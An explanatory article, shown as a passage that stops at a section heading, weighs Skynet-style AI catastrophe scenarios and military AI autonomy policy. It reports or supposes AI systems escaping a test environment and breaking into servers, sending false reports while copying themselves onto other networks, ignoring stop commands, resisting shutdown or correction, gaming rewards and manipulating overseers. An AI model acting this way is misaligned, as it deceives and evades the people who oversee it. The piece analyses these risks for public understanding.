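# How plausible are Skynet-style catastrophes from AI in armed forces, policing and software?

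## What is the Skynet fear, and what would have to happen for it to come true?

Skynet is a fictional military computer system in the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. It turns against the people who run it and kills most of humanity. The name now also stands for the fear that a state will put artificial intelligence (AI) in command of its weapons and then be unable to regain control of them.

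People use the Skynet label loosely. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning technology that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before anyone has agreed on the rules. Years later a Reddit user announced that Skynet had arrived under the name Lavender, an Israeli program that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, reported both remarks and a newer term, "Skynet Day", for 22 July 2026 and the alarm over an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic, told colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

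A weapon not covered by agreed rules, a ranked list of suspects and a program that breaks into servers pose different dangers. The film's plot is a good starting point for telling them apart, because it requires several things to go wrong at once.

### The story

*Terminator 2* (1991) tells the Skynet story most fully. A company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of computers to the US military. Its computers fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews, so Congress funds a larger system, Skynet. On 4 August 1997 Skynet takes over strategic defence, including nuclear missiles, and humans no longer make the decisions. It learns faster than anyone expected. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies in the United States, and three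 billion people die.

In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet takes control differently. The armed forces have built it but hesitate to give it full command. It spreads through the internet disguised as a computer virus, and the officers in charge release it onto their own networks to remove the virus. When the heroes go looking for a central computer to destroy, they find that there isn't one because Skynet is software running on thousands of machines.

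### Five conditions

Without the time travel and the robots, the plot rests on five conditions:

- The AI is capable enough to plan and carry out an attack.
- It has authority over weapons, or a way to take it.
- Its aims conflict with those of its operators.
- The means of stopping it fail.
- The weapons or systems it can affect are destructive enough.

A Skynet with the same hostility and a warehouse to run would have been a problem for the warehouse.

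Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar list by a different route in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They name three factors behind the scenarios that worry them most: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Authority and destructive reach belong to the environment, and they count evading the off switch among the capabilities. The film's plot is a reason to list the off switch separately, since it can also fail because people built it badly or were too slow to use it.

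**Capability.** Much of the current concern is about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Most current AI agents are built around a language model. An agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line: the model writes a command, other software runs it, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. An agent can therefore try to break into a server, read the error message and try something else, whereas a chatbot can only describe how to do it. Bengio and colleagues list long-range planning, deception, evading monitoring, persuading people and self-copying among the relevant abilities. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

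**Authority.** The plainest way to give a machine authority over force is an autonomous weapon: one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. That follows the US Defense Department's directive on the subject, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets it out for members of Congress. The directive sorts weapons by where the person stands:

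- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The directive's version is a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected, which takes in guided missiles that steer themselves after launch.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody does either.

States have not agreed on an international definition, and the American one may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The version that the Congressional Research Service describes leaves out cyber capabilities, so an agent that attacks computer networks with no supervision would fall outside it.

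Authority can shift less visibly through a decision-support system, software that analyses information and suggests targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are examples. Lavender gives people a score from 0 to 100, while Gospel sifts intelligence and proposes targets for strikes. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its analysts examine such suggestions independently, together with senior officers. This review formally keeps a human in the loop, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make it less effective. If an officer approves every suggestion within seconds, the software's output largely determines the decision, even though the officer still has formal authority.

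A system can also have authority that nobody gave it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the research organisation Apollo Research, separates a system's permissions from its affordances, meaning the resources and openings within its reach. An agent that manages spare parts for an air force may have no permission to touch mission planning, but it has the affordance if the two systems share a network and somebody left a password in a shared folder.

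**Conflicting aims.** An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. This can happen without any ill intent. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place, and nobody could have told the difference from its score until the coin moved. "Aim" here refers to behaviour, in that the system keeps steering towards some outcome. It takes a separate argument to explain why such a system might also resist being switched off.

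**The means of stopping the system would have to fail.** Researchers usually call this loss of control, but they use the term for very different things. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent ignored every stop command for an afternoon until an engineer unplugged it, the European wording would plausibly cover the incident. The stricter definition would not, because the engineer could easily regain control.

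In the broad sense, loss of control is any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Because people disagree about what should count, Stix and colleagues grade outcomes by severity. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Grading seems more useful than arguing over one threshold, since a claim that control has been lost means little without details of how long the loss lasted and how much harm it did.

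**Destructive reach.** A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or a lasting loss of human control. Nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear weapons) is an obvious candidate for a system that could cause harm on that scale. Barrett and colleagues list it with power grids and financial systems among the critical systems where losing control could lead to catastrophe. Skynet fired American missiles only to provoke Russia into a counterattack, which killed people in the United States. An AI system that could convince a nuclear power it was under attack might therefore cause a catastrophe without controlling any nuclear weapons itself.

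### Why consciousness and hatred are not on the list

None of the five conditions requires a machine to be self-aware or hostile, although in the film it attacks because it becomes self-aware and sees people as a threat. A launch order has the same effect whether or not the computer that sends it experiences anything. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the dangerous capabilities only by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious or sentient.

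One item on their list, "situational awareness", does sound like the film. It is a system's ability to obtain and use information about itself or its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Evaluators can measure this ability, and it matters because a system that behaves well only in tests will still pass them. But a system could have a lot of situational awareness without any inner life, because the term refers only to obtaining and using information.

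An AI would not have to hate people to cause a catastrophe. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the example of an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric scheme and drowns the ants there without bearing them any ill will. Indifference is enough if the system is powerful and people are in the way. Some of the scenarios that share Skynet's name do not require even these conditions.

### Four scenarios

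The first is the one in the film, an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting power over people against their will. In a hypothetical case, a government hands an AI system its military supply chain, then its network defences, then its drone fleet, each time because the last step went well. For two years the system sends commanders slightly false readiness reports and copies itself onto the networks of allied states. When ministers decide to replace it, the drones stop taking their orders and the copies shut technicians out. All five conditions have to hold, and keep holding, because people would keep trying to win back control. A takeover would not require a nuclear war, and power over food, electricity and police might be enough.

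Accidental escalation is a conflict that starts or worsens because of an error, or a chain of automated reactions, that nobody intended. For example, two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drone boats set to return fire. One boat's sensor mistakes a fisherman's flare for a missile, and the boat shoots. The other side's boats shoot back. On both shores, decision-support software detects what looks like a planned attack and recommends strikes on the enemy's radar stations. Officers who believe they have four minutes to decide approve the strikes.

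No machine in that story has hostile aims, and some of them work exactly as designed. Barrett and colleagues stress that danger in control systems can come from the way the parts interact, even when no part is at fault. Stix and colleagues add that malfunctions might still occur even if misalignment were entirely solved. The machines also don't need to be very intelligent or to escape human control permanently. People only have to lose control for a few minutes, at the wrong moment, near weapons that matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, both navies lose control of the strait without any AI gaining it.

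A runaway cyber agent is an AI that attacks or spreads through computer networks and that its operators can no longer stop. Suppose an intelligence service sends an agent to copy files from a foreign shipping ministry. To survive being blocked, the agent installs itself on rented servers. It then breaks into everything that runs the same software as the ministry, including several ports and a hospital group. The service sends a stop command, but some of the copies never receive it. This agent needs skill at hacking and at keeping itself running, but it has no authority over weapons and no goal of harming humanity. Its misalignment is narrow, in that it carries an ordinary task past the limits its operators had in mind. Whether this becomes a catastrophe depends on which networks the agent gets into and what relies on them.

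In the last scenario, a seizure of power, the AI obeys orders instead of rebelling as it does in the film. A person or small group uses it in place of soldiers, police or officials to take or keep control of a state. For example, a president loses an election and orders the capital's police to clear the parliament building. Enough officers refuse that the order would normally fail, but the president's office has its own drones and surveillance agents, which obey it. The AI is perfectly aligned with its commander and the off switch works, but the wrong people control the switch. Chin and colleagues observe that control is relative, so one group can hold it while another has lost it, as the courts, the parliament and the voters have here.

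| | Capable AI | Authority over weapons | Conflicting aims | Means of stopping it fail | Destructive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Very capable over long periods | Needed, given or taken | Needed | Needed, and lastingly | Enough to hold people down |
| Accidental escalation | Modest skill will do | Needed, if only through advice that people follow | Not needed | Needed for minutes or hours | Needed; the opponent's weapons count too |
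| Runaway cyber agent | Strong at hacking and copying itself | Not needed; access to networks will do | A task carried too far will do | Needed | Depends on the networks it enters |
| Seizure of power | Able to replace soldiers, police or officials | Needed, given by the commander | Not needed; obedience is the danger | Everyone except the commander must fail to stop it | Enough to subdue a country |

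One scenario can lead to another. A runaway cyber agent that knocked out a country's early-warning radar could start an accidental escalation, and a ruler who had replaced the army with machines would have done much of the preparatory work for an AI takeover. The scenarios still call for different evidence and safeguards. Proof that no AI system would ever resist its operators would remove the main ingredient of a takeover, but it would not reduce the danger from the drone boats or the president. A perfectly reliable off switch in the commander's hands would not protect the parliament. A strict rule that a person must approve every shot would constrain the drone boats but not an agent loose in a hospital's network.

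## How much authority have armed forces given to AI?

As of late 2026, armed forces let software do much of the finding, sorting and steering that leads up to an attack, and in a few kinds of weapon it also chooses the target and fires. No government has announced giving an AI anything like the control Skynet was given. Machines' authority is spread across many separate systems, and some have much more than others.

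| Kind of system | What it does without further approval | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for staff, such as GenAI.mil | Drafts, summarises, answers questions | Decide whether to use the answer |
| Targeting and battle-management software, such as Maven and Delta | Merges sensor feeds, marks possible targets | Choose the targets and order the strikes |
| Drones with automatic final guidance | Follows a chosen target and hits it, even with the radio link gone | Choose the target and order the attack |
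| Automatic defences, such as the Phalanx gun | Detects, selects and shoots at incoming missiles | Switch it on, set its limits, watch, switch it off |
| Drones that search for targets themselves | Finds, selects and attacks | Decide where and when to launch, and at what kind of target |

### From staff chatbots to automatic guns

GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. The chatbots have no authority over weapons, but they can still affect how people use weapons, because an analyst may paste an answer into a report that a commander then acts on.

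Maven Smart System, American software for intelligence and targeting, is more directly involved in attacks. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made it a formal programme of record, according to CSIS. Its main attraction is speed. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that AI-assisted systems helped it reach that pace. That works out at one target every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a single target, but it gives an idea of how much checking the staff had to fit into a day.

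Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send in through a chatbot. CSIS estimates that Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses up hundreds of thousands of drones every month, and argues that nobody could manage such a fleet without a shared system like Delta.

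The weapons that have had authority to fire the longest are defensive. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and shoot at it without further orders. Patriot air-defence batteries have a similar mode. A missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds, too little time to approve each shot. Weapons like these don't need modern AI. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. Phalanx has the narrow job of defending one ship against fast objects coming towards it.

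The limits are moving fastest for drones. In August 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology, according to the news agency UNN's report *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*.

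### One drone attack, step by step

One example is an attack on a parked armoured vehicle by a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera. CSIS counts three to six people involved in such a strike: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. With the functions the Ukrainian ministry describes, the attack would go roughly as follows.

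1. A reconnaissance drone films a line of trees. Software picks out a shape and labels it as a vehicle.
2. An operator checks the picture against the positions of friendly units. **A person decides** whether this is an enemy vehicle.
3. The commander weighs the target against the risk to anyone nearby. **A person decides** to attack.
4. The attack drone flies out. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, it finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored maps.
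5. The pilot sees the vehicle on the screen and locks the drone onto it. **A person decides**, for the last time.
6. Jamming cuts the radio link. The drone keeps the vehicle in view and steers into it. Nobody can call it back.
7. Another drone films the result, software helps to assess the damage, and **a person decides** whether to send a second drone.

The ministry stressed that a human makes the final decision, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *Сили оборони застосовують уже понад 70 систем на базі ШІ* (2026). This fairly describes the third and fifth steps. At the sixth, however, the person who was in the loop to approve the attack is no longer on the loop to interrupt it, and neither is anyone else. If a child walks up to the vehicle in the last seconds before the drone hits, the pilot can do nothing.

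The same is true of an artillery shell, and American rules treat a weapon of this kind as semi-autonomous because an operator picked the target. But software adds a risk that a shell doesn't have, because a drone that loses sight of a vehicle behind smoke might start following a different one.

### Attacks with no operator

A larger change comes when software also takes over the second, third and fifth steps. The best-known claim that this has happened comes from a United Nations panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 the panel described fighting there the year before, in which government-aligned forces pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons used to hunt these troops. It called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its users had programmed it to attack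 without a data link to an operator. Newspapers soon reported the first killing by an autonomous drone.

The panel's text supports less than that. It mentioned the Kargu-2 alongside remotely piloted aircraft without separating what each had done, and it identified no attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. The manufacturer, STM, later insisted that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses the button. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, and it had earlier advertised the drone's autonomy. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible but unproven, partly because a wreck rarely shows which mode the drone was flying in.

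In two cases from 2026, drones may have selected and attacked people without an operator, but neither case is proven. According to a report published on 10 June, Ukrainian forces sent out ten "Terminator" drones, which lost their communications link, then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, killing Russian soldiers. Homeland Security Newswire traces the account to a Ukrainian drone developer, who had a product to promote. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had flown fully autonomously. Without an antenna, it is very unlikely to have had a pilot, so this is stronger evidence of autonomy than anything from Libya. But a camera and a chip can also guide a drone to coordinates that somebody entered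 before take-off, so the wreck doesn't establish that software selected the three victims.

Experts contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, about how common such weapons are. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, but later in the same paper it states that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Differing definitions explain some of this. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a machine receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. A drone that flies to a set area and dives at the first thing resembling a tank falls well short of that, but it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

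### What American policy allows

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It sets out a standard and a review procedure. It does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, although people often take it for a ban.

The Pentagon's standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional Research Service note (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself. The standard does not require a "human in the loop". That phrase appeared nowhere in the 2012 version of the policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

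Under the procedure, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. Supervised defensive guns such as Phalanx are exempt from this review, as are weapons that pursue only targets an operator has picked. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* provides for notice of such waivers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is in practice. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about it, the Pentagon refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

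Since January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders have pushed to adopt AI quickly. A strategy memo that month announced an "AI-first" fighting force. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which led to an open dispute. In a speech the same month Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

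In April the military revised its targeting doctrine, the manual for deciding what to fire at, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried the story in late June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of over-reliance on AI and serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

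Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both positions can be accurate if the official meant current practice and the doctrine concerns future practice. Even so, "always" is an odd word for a practice that the department's own planners expect to change, and the Pentagon can decide which decisions count as "critical operational decisions." Another official went further and told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that Directive 3000.09 itself states that an operator has always been in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's reading.

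The doctrine has shifted from keeping an officer "in the loop", who must approve each attack, to keeping one "on the loop", who only monitors attacks and can stop them. An attack therefore goes ahead if the officer is too busy to respond, whereas under the earlier arrangement it would not.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, was supposed to clarify the rules. It ordered yearly reviews of the directive, with the first update due within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there had been no public report of a new directive, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

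Analysts had meanwhile argued over what the update should contain. CSIS wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to kill is increasingly made in that software. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured a more modest update.

The memorandum also requires that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on. This restriction on companies is understandable, because no commander wants a supplier to cut off software during a battle. But it also removes an outside check on a government that misuses the system. Losing that check matters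 more for the risk of a seizure of power than for the risk of a machine revolt.

Some Pentagon AI projects fall short of the department's principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published the answers of ten officials, each involved with one of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Without monitoring, people might not realize that a system needs to be stopped. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten answers can't represent all 300 projects.

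Congress may tighten the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a record of how each system chose its targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. Liang says it is uncertain whether the draft will become law. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authority from Congress, although the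 memo's signatories expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers if lawmakers are slow. Its approved mission is mostly to build, supply and use cheap uncrewed machines in large numbers, with human commanders in charge.

### Russia and China

Apart from Ukraine, Russia has the most combat experience with autonomy. Besides the V2U, it is building a battle-management system called Svod, and its drone units use the Glaz/Groza programs, which came from civilian work and demand at the front. CSIS says Russia develops such weapons without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western forces accept. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Ukrainian investigators who examine wrecks. These investigators have good access to the hardware but no reason to play down the threat.

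Much less is known about China. Its armed forces have made "intelligentised" warfare an official goal, and they showed uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade revealed little about whether people or machines decide when to fire. China's diplomacy is more informative. In a position paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, its delegation defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that had all of five features, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. This definition would cover Skynet but not a drone that searches for and kills people and can be switched off. China could therefore support a ban on weapons that meet the definition, and the ban would still allow nearly everything now being built.

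### What the rules between states require

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Those who use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. States have not agreed on specific rules for weapons whose users may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

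Countries also disagree on the standard of human involvement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, lists some of the standards. Britain's current rule refers to "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". The difference matters in practice because an officer can exercise judgement once, before launch, but control suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does afterwards.

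The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most states supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed it, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on the word "develop" instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television.

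The result is a two-year mandate for government experts to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, A News reported. The full Assembly had already passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, with Russia voting against. But such resolutions don't bind states, and the Geneva forum works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement.

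Supporters of a treaty argue that software cannot make the judgements the law requires and that there may be nobody to hold responsible when it fails. The UN human rights office also warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged states to act before armies come to rely on autonomous weapons.

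The opponents set out their reasons at the previous review conference, in 2021. American diplomats preferred a non-binding text, which they thought would clarify what existing law requires and encourage responsible conduct. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The same AI also serves civilian and military purposes, so it was unclear how far a restriction should extend. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* also attributed the resistance to the two countries' large arms industries. Another objection has grown stronger since then, which is that a state that keeps its promise could face an enemy that doesn't. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to verify which version of the software a drone was carrying on a given day.

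A treaty like the one campaigners propose would restrict drones that hunt for people on their own. It would be less likely to affect targeting software that leaves final approval to an officer, although such software may influence far more attacks.

### Which of the five conditions do present deployments meet?

Armed forces have given AI authority over some individual weapons, but not over whole forces. The Phalanx gun selects targets and fires on its own, a few drones probably do too, and American policy permits more weapons of this kind. People still decide which units fight and where, and they launch the drones.

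Some drones are designed to fly the last stretch to their target without a communications link, and during that time their operators cannot stop them. This lasts only until the drone hits something or its battery runs out. Nothing suggests that a deployed military system has resisted a general order to stand down. Each of these drones carries one small warhead, which limits the damage it can do, and nuclear weapons are still controlled separately.

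There is a gap between the AI systems that can plan and those that can shoot. The software on a drone recognises vehicles and people but could not organise a campaign. Language models can help to plan one, but they are mostly used in offices, and people carry out the plans. The Pentagon is narrowing this gap. In June it announced an interoperable network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer promised that the network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

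The remaining condition is that the AI has aims that conflict with those of its operators. Nothing known about these deployments suggests that it does. A drone that dives at the wrong truck has misidentified its target rather than pursued a goal of its own.

Today's armed forces are much closer to an accidental escalation than to the events of the film. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, Thorne argues that fallible software, misplaced trust and increasingly autonomous weapons are enough to cause a catastrophe. The United States and Russia, which both have nuclear arsenals, already deploy automatic weapons and software that informs decisions to strike.

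## Why might an AI work against the people who command it?

Nobody has shown that a deployed weapon has aims of its own. The case for expecting this of future systems is theoretical and predates modern chatbots. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case with a chess-playing robot. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so if the robot can foresee being unplugged and act to prevent it, doing so is a good way to win more. Breaking into other computers and running copies of itself there would also help. Omohundro likened the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although nobody had programmed the robot to fear death or to want anything except to win.

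### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system plans: it predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses those that serve a goal.
2. Its goal differs from what people want.
3. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with that goal, as they do with most goals.
4. Nothing else in the system outweighs those reasons when people stand in the way.

Omohundro counted any system as planning if it picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever its internal design. But the premise that an AI plans excludes a lot of military equipment. The Phalanx gun, for example, reacts to fast objects approaching a ship but doesn't predict what would happen if the crew tried to switch it off.

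In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a system with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, an AI could be brilliant at planning and have the sole goal of counting grains of sand. The thesis is about which combinations are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

The evidence that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend comes from small experiments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming, which means satisfying instructions in a way that defeats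 their purpose. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, as the coin-collecting agent did.

Survival and resources are instrumental goals, meaning they are worth having because they help achieve something else, as money does. Bostrom listed five that would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's present goals is the least obvious. If engineers retrain the chess robot to play draughts, it will win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown.

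Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. One that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recount them, as long as the extra checks had no downside for it. But Bostrom noted that an agent may do better not to seek more resources if it lacks the technology to exploit them or has equally strong rivals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

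Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that intelligent agents will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. This is a real gap in the argument, and a lot depends on whether an AI system has anything that works like scruples and how strongly it affects the system's behavior.

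An AI with good intentions might still work against the people who command it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI whose settled goal is human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but manipulating the few people who can override the system would barely reduce total welfare. The AI could therefore leave them their formal authority and make sure they never used it. In an armed force, those people might be a handful of officers. Clark concedes that this establishes an incentive but not its strength, so it isn't a prediction.

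### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about what sounded like a real case. According to Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but a human operator had the final say on each target and sometimes refused. In his account, the drone killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The journalists Stratton and Kehrt recall that social media filled with references to Skynet.

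None of this happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such test, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no further details of where it came from. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, rated the claim false. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. His story isn't evidence of how drones behave, but it contains a scoring problem worth working through.

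Suppose the drone finds ten targets worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. Obeying earns 70 points and ignoring the vetoes earns 100, so any penalty above 30 points for ignoring them makes obeying score higher. But that penalty covers only vetoes the drone receives, and the drone can prevent the operator from sending any. The table shows what happens if the trainers set each penalty at 40 points.

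| What the drone does | No penalties | Penalty for ignoring vetoes | Second penalty, for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the three vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ignores the three vetoes | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator before any veto | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Destroys the tower before any veto | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The trainers could penalise attacks on the tower too, but the drone might then score 100 by flying behind a hill, out of radio range. Each penalty works for the conduct it covers, but someone has to anticipate everything that needs a penalty.

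### What the power-seeking theorems prove

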